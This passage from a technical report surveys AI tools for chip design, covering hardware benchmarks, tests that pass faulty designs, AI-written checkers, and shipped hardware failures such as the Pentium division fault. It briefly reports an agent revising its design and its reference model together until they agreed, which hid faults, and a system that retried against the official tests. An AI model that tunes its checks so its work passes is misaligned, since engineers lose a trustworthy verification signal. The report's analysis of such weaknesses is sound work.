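| Itoh and Kadomoto's processor | Set goals and approved work | Running on an FPGA board |
| Jalapeño | Led the design and implementation | Manufactured chip, deployment planned |
| Quilter's computer | Chose and connected the components | Working circuit boards |
| Noyron's engine | Wrote the design rules | Test firing |

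None of these cases provides a failure rate. People choose which demonstrations to publish, and they publish ones that worked. Krishna and colleagues tested Design Conductor 2.0 on many tasks but describe four. The other results may have been just as good, but without them readers can't calculate what share of designs succeeded.

Even a series of designs that wasn't selected for success would have to be long to show that a system is reliable. A system that fails on 30% of its designs would still succeed four times in a row about a quarter of the time, so a tester can't distinguish a good pipeline from a mediocre one by a handful of successes. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 successes in a row on independent designs, or 299 for a rate below 1%.

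Verkor's and Hsu's pipelines counted as successful when their designs passed simulation and the layout tools' checks. Human teams also run such checks before tape-out, and most of their chips still need a respin. A design that passes every check has therefore reached the point where a human team would send it to the factory. How often the pipelines' designs would fail in silicon is still unknown.

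These demonstrations were also easier than much commercial work because of the products chosen. A RISC-V processor has a public specification, ready-made tests and a trusted reference model, and encryption circuits and adders have similar aids. The chips in the Siemens surveys often had specifications that were wrong or changed during the project. Those chips also included analogue circuits and firmware, which Verkor's and Hsu's projects did not test.

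A fairer trial on small chips would be affordable. Samples of 59 designs would cost about €265,000 at Europractice's price for the smallest 65-nanometre order. If all the designs fitted on one shared run, the results would arrive in about ten weeks. The organisers would need to fix the list of designs in advance, send every finished layout to the factory and publish the failures. The result would apply only to small digital chips on an old process. The masks alone for 59 designs at 3 nanometres would cost more than $2 billion if each design needed a separate set.

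## Controlled tests of AI at writing and checking hardware

Benchmarks avoid the main weakness of published demonstrations because their organisers fix the tasks in advance and count the failures. The tasks are much smaller than a whole chip. Most require only a single block, such as a divider or a serial port, and many answers are under 100 lines of RTL.

### How a hardware benchmark works

The AI receives a written description of a block, a list of its input and output signals, and sometimes the code of neighbouring blocks. It returns RTL, which the organisers simulate with a test program the AI has never seen. This program feeds in values, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and passes the design only if every check succeeds.

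Organisers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes. If two of a model's five attempts pass, its pass@1 is 40%. The chance that at least one of two attempts passes is 70%, because three of the ten possible pairs contain no passing design. Scores from systems that allow different numbers of attempts are therefore hard to compare.

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes CVDP, a benchmark of 783 problems that passed quality checks, out of 1,313 written by about 35 hardware engineers. The problems cover 13 kinds of task, including writing RTL, repairing it, writing tests and answering questions about code. In June 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@1 of 34% on the single-answer code problems. Models were especially bad at writing checkers, the part of a test program that decides whether an output is right,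 and none exceeded 11% on the single-answer problems of that kind. According to Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0*, a June 2026 update added 100 larger problems from open-source projects, with bugs placed by hand.

*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI models on writing 44 Verilog modules, repairing 89 faulty ones and writing 132 reference models. The tests combine hand-written cases with more than 1,000 random ones. In January 2026, Claude 4.5 Opus had a pass@1 of 31% for writing modules and 13% for writing reference models in Python.

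Two older benchmarks, VerilogEval and RTLLM, are now mainly of historical interest. Their modules are short and self-contained, and AI systems were passing over 95% of them before ChipBench appeared.

### How current models score

*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results on both benchmarks. ChipArc is a system of agents that writes, tests and repairs RTL. The table shows its results with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, at one or two dollars per solved CVDP task. Decimal values are averages over three runs.

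| Tasks | Number | Passed on first draft | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP, single-answer RTL problems | 302 | 182 | 286 |
| CVDP, problems for agents | 92 | – | 88.7 |
| CVDP, problems inside large projects | 75 | 36 | 73 |
| ChipBench, module writing | 43 | – | 38.3 |

The final scores can't be compared directly with the 34% from 2025, because when a design failed, ChipArc showed the model part of the official test results and let it try again. Engineers also simulate a design until it passes, but using the official tests this way means they are no longer an independent check. The first drafts are a better comparison, and they passed on 60% of the single-answer problems, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 43% of the same kinds of problem.

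The 302 problems also leave out much of the checking work. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), which uses the same subset, explains that 187 problems on writing tests and assertions need a commercial simulator from Cadence. Those 187 problems include the checker problems, on which the 2025 models did worst.

In *BEHAVE*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) hid the official checks until the agent had submitted its final design, but let it write and run its own tests. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 96% of 115 CVDP problems that ask for RTL from a description. It passed 85% of 60 new problems, which generally need longer code, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best on these, passing 88%. Wu and colleagues had corrected inconsistencies in the older benchmarks' specifications, which made those problems fairer but also easier than many real assignments. They used the stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 only in an experiment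 on circuit size and speed, so the best achievable scores are probably higher.

### Designs that pass their tests and are still wrong

A test program tries only some of the possible inputs. Of the 448 CVDP designs that had passed, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues checked 216 against another version of the same circuit, such as the original code before someone inserted a bug. For most of the 216, a formal tool searched every allowed input over the first 20 clock cycles for a difference in output. They also reran many of the official tests with new random numbers.

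At least 31 of the 448 designs (7%) were wrong, and the true total is probably higher because more than half of the designs had no other version to compare against. One faulty design was a network receiver that marked every valid packet as an error. Another was a stopwatch that failed with 21 of 40 sets of random numbers and had passed the official run by luck. Errors were much more common in repairs inside large projects, where 13 of the 46 designs checked were wrong, although one of these faults affected only speed.

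Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues then measured how well the tests catch errors by making small changes to working designs. Of the changes that altered a circuit's behaviour, CVDP's tests caught 74% and ChipBench's caught 93%. Six of the CVDP test programs would pass any design, and one of those six compared its own model with itself. Tests can also reject correct designs. *GateTruth* (2026) describes an RTLLM test that reports 20 failures for the benchmark's own reference design because it reads a clock signal at the exact moment the signal changes.

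*LLMs in Digital EDA*, a review by Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026), cites a much higher failure rate, with 44.2% of designs that passed their tests failing a formal comparison with a reference. Some of those designs may have been correct. If the specification doesn't fix how many clock cycles a calculation takes, a correct design can give its answer one cycle later than the reference and fail a cycle-by-cycle comparison. The 7% and 44.2% figures come from different models and tasks, so neither is a general failure rate for AI-written RTL.

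### AI as the checker

Engineers verify a block by building a test environment around it. The environment includes code that drives the inputs, code that checks the outputs, and counters that record coverage, meaning how much of the design or its specification the tests have exercised.

*AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that builds such environments on nine designs of 323 to 27,591 lines. The system receives the RTL, a written specification and a table of the block's registers. It writes tests, runs them, and adds more for code they didn't reach. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a run took about two and a half minutes and cost $0.11. The tests executed an average of 74.5% of the lines and 88.4% of the branches, which are the alternatives at each decision in the code. When asked for the tests in a single step, Claude didn't produce a working environment for any of the nine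 designs.

AgentDV did well on timers and serial ports, which software controls through a few registers. It did worse on encryption blocks. For one block, the tests covered 93% of the branches but only 37% of the lines, because they never ran the full sequence of loading a key, loading the data and starting the calculation.

Goli and colleagues report an 81% pass rate for the generated tests, which is the share of working tests that ran without an error on designs assumed to be correct. This doesn't measure how well the tests find faults, because a test that checked nothing would also pass. The researchers did not plant faults in the designs to see how many the tests would catch.

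*UCAgent* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that AI can find real faults in hardware designs. The paper's system guides a model through 31 stages, from reading the specification to analysing failures, and ordinary software checks each stage before the next begins. It completed all the stages on four blocks of 268 to 3,483 lines, usually in one to three hours. Code coverage ranged from about 55% to 98.5%. On a fifth block, a 1,283-line floating-point adder that nobody had verified before, it found three real faults in the handling of special values such as infinity.

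The sixth block had 155,408 lines, and UCAgent could not finish it alone. With engineers' help, the work took eight hours. Engineers had also designed the 31 stages, dividing up the steps where models failed most often. These results suggest that AI can now do useful checking on small blocks, but the three faults it found don't show how many it missed.

Engineers can also state formal properties, which are rules that a circuit must obey for every allowed input. A property might require that every request receives an answer within four clock cycles. *FVEval* (2024) tests whether language models can write such rules in SystemVerilog by having them translate English descriptions into equivalent formal logic. If the description is wrong, even an accurate translation produces a wrong rule. In CVDP's 2025 results, the best model passed only 23% of the single-answer problems on writing assertions.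 ChipArc's high scores don't update that figure because they exclude those problems.

### How coverage can be complete while a fault remains

Suppose a block should reject any message whose stated length is eight bytes or more, but the code rejects only lengths above eight. Tests with stated lengths of three and twelve exercise both branches, so line and branch coverage are 100%, but neither test tries a length of exactly eight, where the fault is.

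Coverage also doesn't depend on whether a test's expected answer is right. In UCAgent's tests of an integer divider, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-Coder-Plus repeatedly wrote the wrong expected result for dividing −2³¹ by −1. RISC-V processors represent whole numbers from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, so the result is one too large to store, and the RISC-V specification defines what the divider must return instead. The tests still reached over 97% of the divider's code and 100% of the functions on the model's own list.

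The divider was already verified, so the test's wrong expectation could only cause a false alarm. If the same model had also designed the divider and made the same mistake in the design, the test would have passed.

### When the designer and the checker share a mistake

Suppose an AI misreads the specification in 5% of its designs. If an independent checker misses 10% of those misreadings, 0.5% of all designs escape with the fault:

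5% × 10% = 0.5%

If the checker is the same model and repeats the misreading 60% of the time, the rate is six times as high:

5% × 60% = 3%

These percentages are illustrative. If a fault costs $100 million, as in the earlier release rule, the difference is worth $2.5 million per design. To get back to 0.5% with the same checker, the pipeline would have to cut its misreadings from 5% to about 0.8% of designs.

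Measured rates are scarce. The closest figures come from Wu and colleagues, who had agents write both the RTL and a reference model from the same specification, then compared each with a hidden correct version. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, on their 60 new problems, before and after two kinds of further training. The last column is calculated from the separate failure rates.

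| Version of the model | RTL wrong | RTL and reference both wrong | Both wrong if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27 | 24 | about 12 |
| Trained on 540 fixed tasks | 16 | 15 | about 5 |
| Trained partly on tasks it found itself | 15 | 14 | about 4 |

Training made the RTL much better, but only one of the last version's 15 faulty designs came with a correct reference model that could have exposed the fault.

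The 93% figure isn't the rate at which the model repeats its misreadings. An independent checker would also fail on some of the harder tasks. Missing files and code that doesn't run count as failures too, and a team would notice those immediately. The two versions may also be wrong in different ways, so comparing them would reveal a problem. But the agent revised them together to make them agree, which can remove the disagreement that would have revealed the fault.

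Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues found that running the same model again can help reveal faulty designs. For 23 CVDP tasks, they compared passing designs from two separate runs, which exposed at least three faulty designs in the second run. Any mistake the model made in both runs would have stayed hidden.

### Making the checks more independent

A reference model from another source can catch a misreading of the specification unless its author made the same one. Verkor's Design Conductor pipeline compared its processor with one such model, Spike. These models exist mainly for published standards, so a company with a new kind of circuit usually has to write its own, which is a lot of work. According to Yu and colleagues, there are one to five verification engineers, who write these models, for every design engineer.

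AI has become much better at this task. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a correct reference for 90% of the new problems. The references only had to calculate the right results, not reproduce what the circuit does on each clock cycle, which makes them easier to write and less likely to copy a mistake in the circuit's timing.

Another option is to use a different model as the checker. In the divider example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both gave the correct result, so either could have caught Qwen's mistake. But models are trained on much of the same public text, and several can misread the same ambiguous sentence, as engineers can. In the illustrative calculation, if a different model repeated 30% of the misreadings, 1.5% of designs would pass the check with an undetected error, half as many as with the same model.

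Deterministic tools, which follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, can make some decisions instead of the AI. AgentDV uses ordinary software to read each register's address and starting value from the table, so the language model can't invent them. ChipArc's controller accepts a change only if the test results improve, regardless of the model's assessment. These tools depend on the quality of the table or the tests, and some of CVDP's tests could not fail. Safety standards also have their own rules for when engineers may rely on a tool.

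### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every input within its stated limits. Verkor's 32-bit adder has too many input pairs to simulate them all, but a formal tool can turn the circuit into logical equations and show that no pair gives a wrong result.

Circuits with memory are harder to check because their behaviour depends on earlier inputs. Bounded model checking considers every allowed sequence of inputs up to a fixed number of clock cycles. If it finds a violation, it gives the engineer the exact sequence that caused it. If it finds none, the rule is proven only up to that limit, so a 20-cycle check from reset can't reveal a counter that overflows after 1,000 cycles. Induction can remove the limit by showing that the rule holds at the start and that, if it holds on one cycle, it also holds on the next. This often requires extra rules about which states the circuit can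 reach, and checking a large circuit can take more time or memory than is available.

Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues ran a bounded formal check on an encryption circuit that ChipArc had designed. After finishing a job, the circuit waited for its start signal to fall before accepting another, so it ignored any new one-cycle start pulse that arrived during that wait. The official tests missed the fault because they always left several cycles between jobs, and a further set of 24 tests missed it too. The check found it with a 12-step sequence, and the repair took eight lines.

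When an AI writes a proof, a computer checks each step, so the AI doesn't have to be reliable. But the proof only shows that the circuit satisfies a rule, so it matters who wrote the rule. Suppose a customer needs answers in the order of the requests, but the rule only requires that every request get an answer. A circuit that mixes up the order satisfies the rule, and the proof is valid. If the same AI misreads the specification and then writes both the circuit and the rule, a proof can't reveal the misreading. Proofs can also miss bugs when engineers assume too much about the inputs. If the engineers had set the formal tool to assume that jobs always arrive several cycles apart, it would have missed the ignored start pulse too.

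A proof about RTL also doesn't cover physical effects, because RTL treats every signal as a 0 or a 1 that arrives on time. In a real chip, the supply voltage can dip when many gates switch at once, a signal can arrive late on a hot day, or a wire can have a manufacturing defect. Engineers check for these with timing and power analysis before tape-out and by testing each chip after manufacture. Analogue circuits, a frequent cause of respins in the Siemens surveys, need their own checks.

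A proof about a program has similar gaps, since it usually assumes the processor works correctly. But developers who discover they left out an important rule can add it, correct the code and release a new version.

### Whether scarce code and slow feedback hold AI back

Zalcberg's essay *AI tools*, which has figures from March 2026, gives four reasons why AI is weaker at chip design than at software. Most RTL is secret, so models have little to learn from. Simulations can run overnight, so agents get few chances to try again. Chip designs must meet a higher standard of correctness, and most of the design tools are closed, with little public documentation.

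RTL is scarce, but estimates of how scarce vary widely. Zalcberg counts fewer than 7,000 GitHub projects tagged as Verilog or SystemVerilog, out of 518 million. This count exaggerates the scarcity because many projects that use these languages aren't tagged. Wang, Yao and colleagues find 178 gigabytes of Python and about 10 gigabytes of Verilog and SystemVerilog in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, a ratio of roughly 17 to 1. Youngman and colleagues put hardware code at less than 0.1% of public code.

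If models struggle because they have seen little RTL, they should do better in a language they know well. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this at UCLA on 11 FPGA tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 either wrote RTL directly or wrote C++, which a high-level synthesis tool turned into RTL. Where both methods produced a valid design, the circuits from C++ ran 2.31 times as fast on average as those from directly written RTL. Letting the agents then improve the generated RTL raised this to 2.62 times. In three further cases, Gemini got a working design only through C++.

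The C++ route also reduced the difference between the models. On six tasks, the weaker model's designs achieved 40% of the stronger one's speed-up when both wrote RTL, and 95% when both used C++.

This fits the data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the synthesis tool also has hardware knowledge built in. In one task, the agent added two short instructions to its C++, and the tool built a circuit that processed 256 items at once. The agent's own RTL handled 32 at a time in one step and 8 in another. The faster circuit used about 22 times as much of the FPGA's basic logic, so a team with limited space might prefer the slower one. GPT-5.6 did better with direct RTL on two small tasks, by factors of 1.78 and 1.85. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and warn that a small change to the agents' instructions might change the results considerably. One of the researchers has a financial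 interest in AMD, which makes the synthesis tool.

Efforts to train models without much RTL provide more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues had a model turn ordinary software into hardware exercises and practise on them, with an automatic checker marking its answers. Training on 60 original tasks plus 100 that the model had found raised its pass rate on the new problems from 55% to 75%, while training on the original 60 alone raised it only to 58%. *RTL-Interact* (2026) reports that practice with feedback from design tools raised CVDP scores by about five or six percentage points over training on examples alone, but its larger model still reached only 48.7%. Both results suggest that a shortage of RTL holds models back, and that practice with a good checker can partly make up for it.

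Results on ChipBench's modules also show the value of feedback. MAGE is an older system of agents, and these scores compare it with ChipArc when both use the same models:

| System of agents | With DeepSeek V3.2 | With Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 38% | 63% |
| ChipArc | 78% | 89% |

With DeepSeek V3.2, changing the system raised the score by 40 points, more than MAGE gained from the newer model. ChipArc had the official test results to guide its repairs, which is better feedback than many real projects can offer. The 38% is an earlier published result on a slightly larger set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

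Zalcberg's point about slow simulations applies more to whole chips than to the small blocks in these benchmarks, where an agent can get many results in an hour. For larger designs, reading the results can be as difficult as waiting for them. In *Back to the Future*, Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026) turned simulation recordings, which can exceed 10 gigabytes, into a database that agents could search. The agents answered 95% of 150 questions correctly, and the researchers concluded that access to data limits this work more than the models' ability does. Most of the questions were fairly simple, such as when a signal first reached a certain value, so the result doesn't show that the agents could find the cause of an unfamiliar fault.

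Companies also report large gains in speed. Wang mentions that Cadence cut one cycle of RTL checking from five weeks to less than a day, though, like the Synopsys figure described earlier, this covers only one part of a project. In the UCLA study, however, neither agent could improve a matrix-multiplication circuit that an automatic tool had generated, because a single simulation took close to the 75-minute limit and left them little room to experiment.

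## Failures after products have shipped

Company filings, recall notices and engineers' reports give the causes of many bugs that reached customers, and often their cost. They also show how much each company could still change after the product had shipped.

### The Pentium's division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, produced two binary digits of the answer at each step of a division. It used the leading digits of the divisor and of what remained to be divided to look up a number from −2 to 2 in a table of 2,048 cells. The number could be slightly too large, because a negative number at the next step could correct it. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuits under a microscope, found 16 cells that held 0 instead of 2. Eleven of them had no effect, but the other five could produce a wrong answer because the error was too large for later steps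 to correct.

The processor reached those five cells only after a particular pattern of carried digits occurred several times in a row, so about one random division in 9 billion went wrong. In the best-known example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof that only divisors with six consecutive ones at a certain place in their binary form were at risk.

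Random tests in simulation had little chance of finding the Pentium's division bug. At 100 divisions a second, a simulation would take almost three years, on average, to produce one wrong answer. A manufactured Pentium could do a million divisions a second and would take about two and a half hours, but someone would have to compare every answer with a trusted one to notice the error.

Accounts differ on how the error got into the table. *Core Technologies* (1995), an article in *BYTE* magazine, describes a script that an engineer wrote to copy the table into the chip's circuits, and Intel said this script left out some entries. *Intel's $475 million error* argues instead that someone used the wrong mathematical boundary for one region of the table. Its evidence is that the missing cells lie exactly along that boundary. Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, said that engineers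 shrank the table late in the project and testers trusted a faulty proof that this was safe. *Intel's $475 million error* questions this account because the older table that Colwell mentions never existed. If the boundary was wrong, the chip would have passed a test that took its expected values from the same calculation.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician outside Intel, found the Pentium's division fault while counting prime numbers. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes a search of more than four months. An inconsistency in June 1994 first led him to an unrelated fault in his compiler. In October he found another inconsistency and traced it to the division of 1 by 824,633,702,441. He repeated the calculation in other programming languages and on other computers, including a display model in an office-supply shop, until the processor was the only remaining explanation. Intel had already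 found the fault in its own tests that summer and was producing samples of a corrected version.

Intel could not correct the Pentium chips it had already sold because their microcode was in permanent memory. Programmers worked around the fault by checking each divisor and rescaling both numbers if the divisor could trigger it, but this protected only programs rebuilt with the extra check. At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. In December, after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel (1994) offered every owner a free replacement for the life of the computer.

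Intel's 1994 annual report records a charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip*, a replacement cost about $30 to make, but it took up factory capacity that could have produced a chip worth $500 to $1,000.

The charge is a poor measure of how much harm the fault did. Intel calculated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, said it could happen every few days. Nicely's estimate was closer to Intel's, and *Intel's $475 million error* mentions nobody else who noticed the fault in ordinary use. MicroDesign Resources (1995) concluded that Intel paid to protect its image, because buyers expected processors, unlike software or cars, to be perfect.

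Intel's next processors could accept microcode patches. When Intel acknowledged a flaw in the Pentium II, it expected to fix the flaw with software and not replace any chips, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intel Confirms Flaw in Latest Chips* (1997).

### Cougar Point's failing ports

In 2011 Intel had to replace chips again, this time because a circuit wore out. The support chip, Cougar Point, connected Intel's new Sandy Bridge processors to disk drives and other devices. It had been shipping since 9 January, according to *Intel finds design error in chip* (Clarke, 2011), and Intel announced the fault on 31 January. Some of the connections to disk drives could weaken until the computer no longer recognised the drive, though the data on it was safe.

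The cause was a transistor in the clock circuit for those connections that received a higher voltage than it could withstand over years of use. Because the transistor worked properly when new, the chip passed Intel's validation. Computer makers found the fault with harsher tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Identifies Cougar Point Chipset Error, Halts Shipments*. Intel expected the fault to affect about 5% of systems over three years.

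No update could strengthen the transistor, but many owners had a simple workaround. Two of the six connections were unaffected, so a computer with only two drives could use those. AnandTech's *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* noted that a laptop built to use only those two would never show the problem. Any other laptop needed a new motherboard because the chip was soldered in place, according to an analyst quoted by TechPowerUp.

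After only 22 days of official shipments, Intel estimated that a chipset fault would cost it $700 million in repairs and replacements and $300 million in lost revenue for the quarter, according to its announcement, reproduced by TechPowerUp. *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money* (Burt, 2011) put the possible cost at upwards of $1 billion. That probably overstates the loss, since Intel expected little effect on revenue for the whole year, so most of the $300 million was delayed sales.

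### Intel's unstable desktop processors

Intel's most recent large failure had causes in both software and silicon. Owners of its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors reported that programs crashed or froze, in some cases after months of normal use. In September 2024, Intel traced the problem to a clock circuit in the processor's cores that ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. As the circuit ages, its clock signal changes shape, and the processor needs a higher voltage to work reliably.

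Four things could expose the circuit to these conditions. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel's guidance allowed. One part of the microcode let the fastest models keep running at high speed when they were hot. Another part requested high voltages too often and for too long. Microcode and motherboard firmware also requested too much voltage when the computer was almost idle.

Intel could correct all of this in computers already sold. It recommended safer settings in May 2024 and released new microcode in June, August and September. A later update, 0x12F, dealt with computers that ran for days under light load. Owners had to wait for their motherboard's manufacturer to include each update in new firmware, and then had to install that firmware.

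Intel described the August update, which limited requests above 1.55 volts, as a preventive measure for processors without symptoms. It explained that high-voltage events can accumulate, so a computer could have aged somewhat before its owner installed the update. Tom's Hardware's *Intel releases extended warranty details for 13th and 14th-gen chips* reported that the update would not fix processors that had already become unstable. A report carried in Slashdot's *No Fix For Intel's Crashing 13th and 14th Gen CPUs* added that an Intel spokesperson did not deny that the damage was permanent.

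Diagnosis was also difficult because a separate manufacturing fault, which had oxidised some of the vertical connections inside earlier chips, causes similar crashes. Intel corrected that fault in early 2023, but told customers there was no practical way to tell the two problems apart on a computer in use.

The total cost isn't public. Intel extended the warranty by two years, to a maximum of five. It said in its 2024 annual report that the problem had reduced sales and might raise warranty costs, but gave no amount. Buyers allege in a lawsuit, *In re Intel Raptor Lake Processor Litigation* (2025), that Intel knew of stability problems from late 2022 and that the final update makes the processors slower. Intel says its own tests found no slowdown beyond the normal variation between runs. No court finding supports either side's claims.

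### Logic faults, circuit faults and wear

The three Intel failures and an older one in Intel's 386 processor show how differently faults in silicon can behave. Some early 386 chips multiplied 32-bit numbers incorrectly, but only at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Intel sold the faulty chips labeled for 16-bit software only.

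| Kind of fault | Example | Chips affected | When it appears | Remedy after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Pentium division | Every chip of that version | Whenever a program uses the wrong pair of numbers | Avoid those numbers in software, or replace the chip |
| Circuit margin | 386 multiplication | Some chips | At certain temperatures, voltages and speeds | Restrict how people use the chip |
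| Wear | Cougar Point, 13th and 14th generation processors | All at risk, some fail | After weeks, months or years | Slow the wear, and replace chips that fail |

These kinds of failure overlap. Cougar Point had a badly designed circuit, and wear exposed the mistake. In the desktop processors, faulty microcode made a vulnerable circuit age faster.

Of these faults, only the Pentium's was in the chip's logic, which is the part most of the AI systems described earlier checked. To prevent the others, a pipeline would also need models of voltage, heat and ageing that match how customers use the chip.

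### Batteries in phones and cars

Samsung released its Galaxy Note 7 phone on 19 August 2016 and recalled it two weeks later, after batteries had caught fire. By then 2.5 million were in circulation. Samsung sent out replacements with batteries from a second supplier, but some of those caught fire too, and it ended production in October. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's expanded recall covered about 1.9 million phones. There were 96 reports of overheating batteries, 13 of burns and 47 of damaged property.

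Samsung published its explanation in January 2017, after testing 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. In the first supplier's batteries, the outer casing left too little room at one corner and bent the electrodes. In the second supplier's, sharp ridges left by welding could pierce the insulation, and some batteries lacked protective tape. The replacement batteries therefore removed one fault and introduced another, as a hurried respin can.

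Samsung used software updates to support the recall, but no update could make the phone safe to use normally. The first updates limited how far the phones would charge, and later ones stopped them from charging at all, so that the remaining owners would return them. Samsung's estimates of its lost profit totaled more than $5 billion.

General Motors tried to solve a battery fault with software before it began replacing hardware. In November 2020 it recalled about 69,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars after several had caught fire, and limited their batteries to 90% of a full charge. The next spring it replaced this limit with software that looked for signs of a faulty battery. Two cars that had received this remedy then caught fire. Investigators found that two manufacturing defects, a torn electrode tab and a folded separator, could cause a fire when both occurred in the same cell. In August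 2021 General Motors extended the recall to every Bolt it had made, about 142,000 cars, and began replacing battery modules.

General Motors put the cost at about $2 billion, or about $14,000 per car, and the supplier, LG, agreed to cover up to $1.9 billion of it. In 2023, General Motors went back to using a software fix for some of the later cars. The new version limited the charge to 80% while it monitored the battery for about 6,200 miles, then restored the full range if it detected no problems. By then, engineers had data from many returned batteries and knew which defects to look for, which was not the case when they wrote the first version.

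### Recalls that need only an update

Many vehicle faults can now be fixed with a software update, which is much cheaper than replacing parts. American law requires a recall for a safety defect whether the fix is a new part or new software, so official recall records include both. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and two months later it recalled about 2.2 million because the text on some warning lights was too small. It fixed both problems with over-the-air updates, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

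A recall of 2 million cars can therefore cost far less than one of 142,000. A fix that is delivered quickly may also be inadequate. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received Tesla's December update, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

In January 2025, Tesla recalled about 239,000 cars because the main computer's circuit board could short-circuit as the car powered up, disabling the rear-view camera. A software update prevented the fault by changing the order in which the parts received power, but Tesla had to replace computers that had already failed or come under damaging stress. Software could also prevent damage to Intel's desktop processors, but processors that were already damaged had to be replaced.

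### Processors that give wrong answers without warning

Some processors occasionally make calculation errors but keep running, so the owner may not notice the fault as they would a crash or a fire. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Companies with very large data centres began to describe it publicly in 2021.

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, describes processor cores, the units in a processor that can each run a program independently, that passed the manufacturer's tests but still produced wrong results. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes the paper's estimate of a few such cores per several thousand machines. It also quotes the example of a core that encrypted data wrongly and made the matching mistake when it decrypted. A test that encrypted and decrypted data on that core would have passed, but decrypting the same data on any other machine would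 have produced gibberish.

Meta, then called Facebook, reported a similar problem in the same year. *Silent data corruptions at scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced missing data to one core in one machine. A program calculated each file's size before decompressing it. When the core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, it returned 0 instead of 156, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core gave correct answers for most other inputs, and engineers had to reduce a large program to about 60 lines of machine instructions before they could reproduce the error reliably.

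Once they had those lines, they could easily repeat the test elsewhere. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reports that adding it to the company's regular checks exposed more faulty machines. Over 18 months, tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly one per thousand. Dixit and colleagues attribute the errors to timing problems, variation in manufacture, gradual degradation and wear at the end of a chip's life.

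Alibaba reported a lower rate in 2023, about 3.6 faulty processors per 10,000 in a population of more than a million. The three companies' figures aren't comparable enough to tell whose processors are better, because Google counted cores per machine, Alibaba counted processors, and each company ran different tests for different lengths of time. More testing also finds more faults, so each rate is a minimum.

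Meta has described two ways to look for the fault. One runs long tests while machines are out of service for maintenance, and takes about six months to reach the whole fleet. The other runs very short tests alongside customers' work. Meta found that the short tests caught about 70% of the same corruptions within 15 days, but some faults appeared only under the longer tests. Neither method repairs the fault, so engineers take the core or the machine out of use, and may have to search for data it has already corrupted.

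Thousands of AI chips can share one calculation, so a wrong number from one can spread to all of them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics chips, and attributed six to silent data corruption. In 2025 the company estimated that about one device in a thousand had a fault that causes such corruption. Also in 2025, Ma and colleagues at Amazon compared training calculations, step by step, between healthy machines and machines that had failed Amazon's production tests. Most errors were small, but the models trained on faulty machines drifted towards different final settings, and some showed sudden jumps in error. The usual measures of training progress often did not show a problem.

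### Why tests before shipping miss these faults

Factory tests miss some faulty chips partly because the tests are short. If a core makes one error a day, on average, under ordinary work, a ten-minute test would catch it less than 1% of the time, even with exactly the right instructions and data. Manufacturers would need far more equipment to test each chip for a day, and many faults also appear only at a particular temperature or voltage.

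Wear makes the problem worse. If a company had run 100 Cougar Point systems normally for three weeks, it would have had about a 9% chance of seeing a failure, assuming failures were spread evenly over three years. The real chance would have been lower, because parts that wear out tend to fail late. Engineers therefore run samples hot and at high voltage so that they age by years in a few weeks. This works when engineers know which conditions cause the damage and how much each contributes. With the 13th and 14th generation processors, some of the damaging voltage came from motherboard settings and microcode, so an ageing test at the voltages the designers intended would have underestimated the wear.

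Other faults affect only a few units. In the United States, about one Galaxy Note 7 in 20,000 was reported to have overheated. A laboratory testing 1,000 phones under the same conditions as ordinary use would have had about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure. A perfect design would not remove this risk, because a supplier can still weld a battery badly.

Millions of customers use more units, for longer and in more varied ways, than a laboratory can. But this use tests the chips only if someone compares their results with correct ones. Google and Meta can do this repeatedly because they own their machines. A chip in a washing machine might make the same kind of error for years without anyone tracing it to the chip, because the owner would blame the machine as a whole.

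An AI pipeline has the same difficulty, and running more simulations before tape-out can't solve it. AI could help after release by searching large numbers of crash reports for a common cause, or by reducing a failing program to a few lines, as Meta's engineers did. That would shorten the time a fault has to spread, but it wouldn't repair the units that already have it.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

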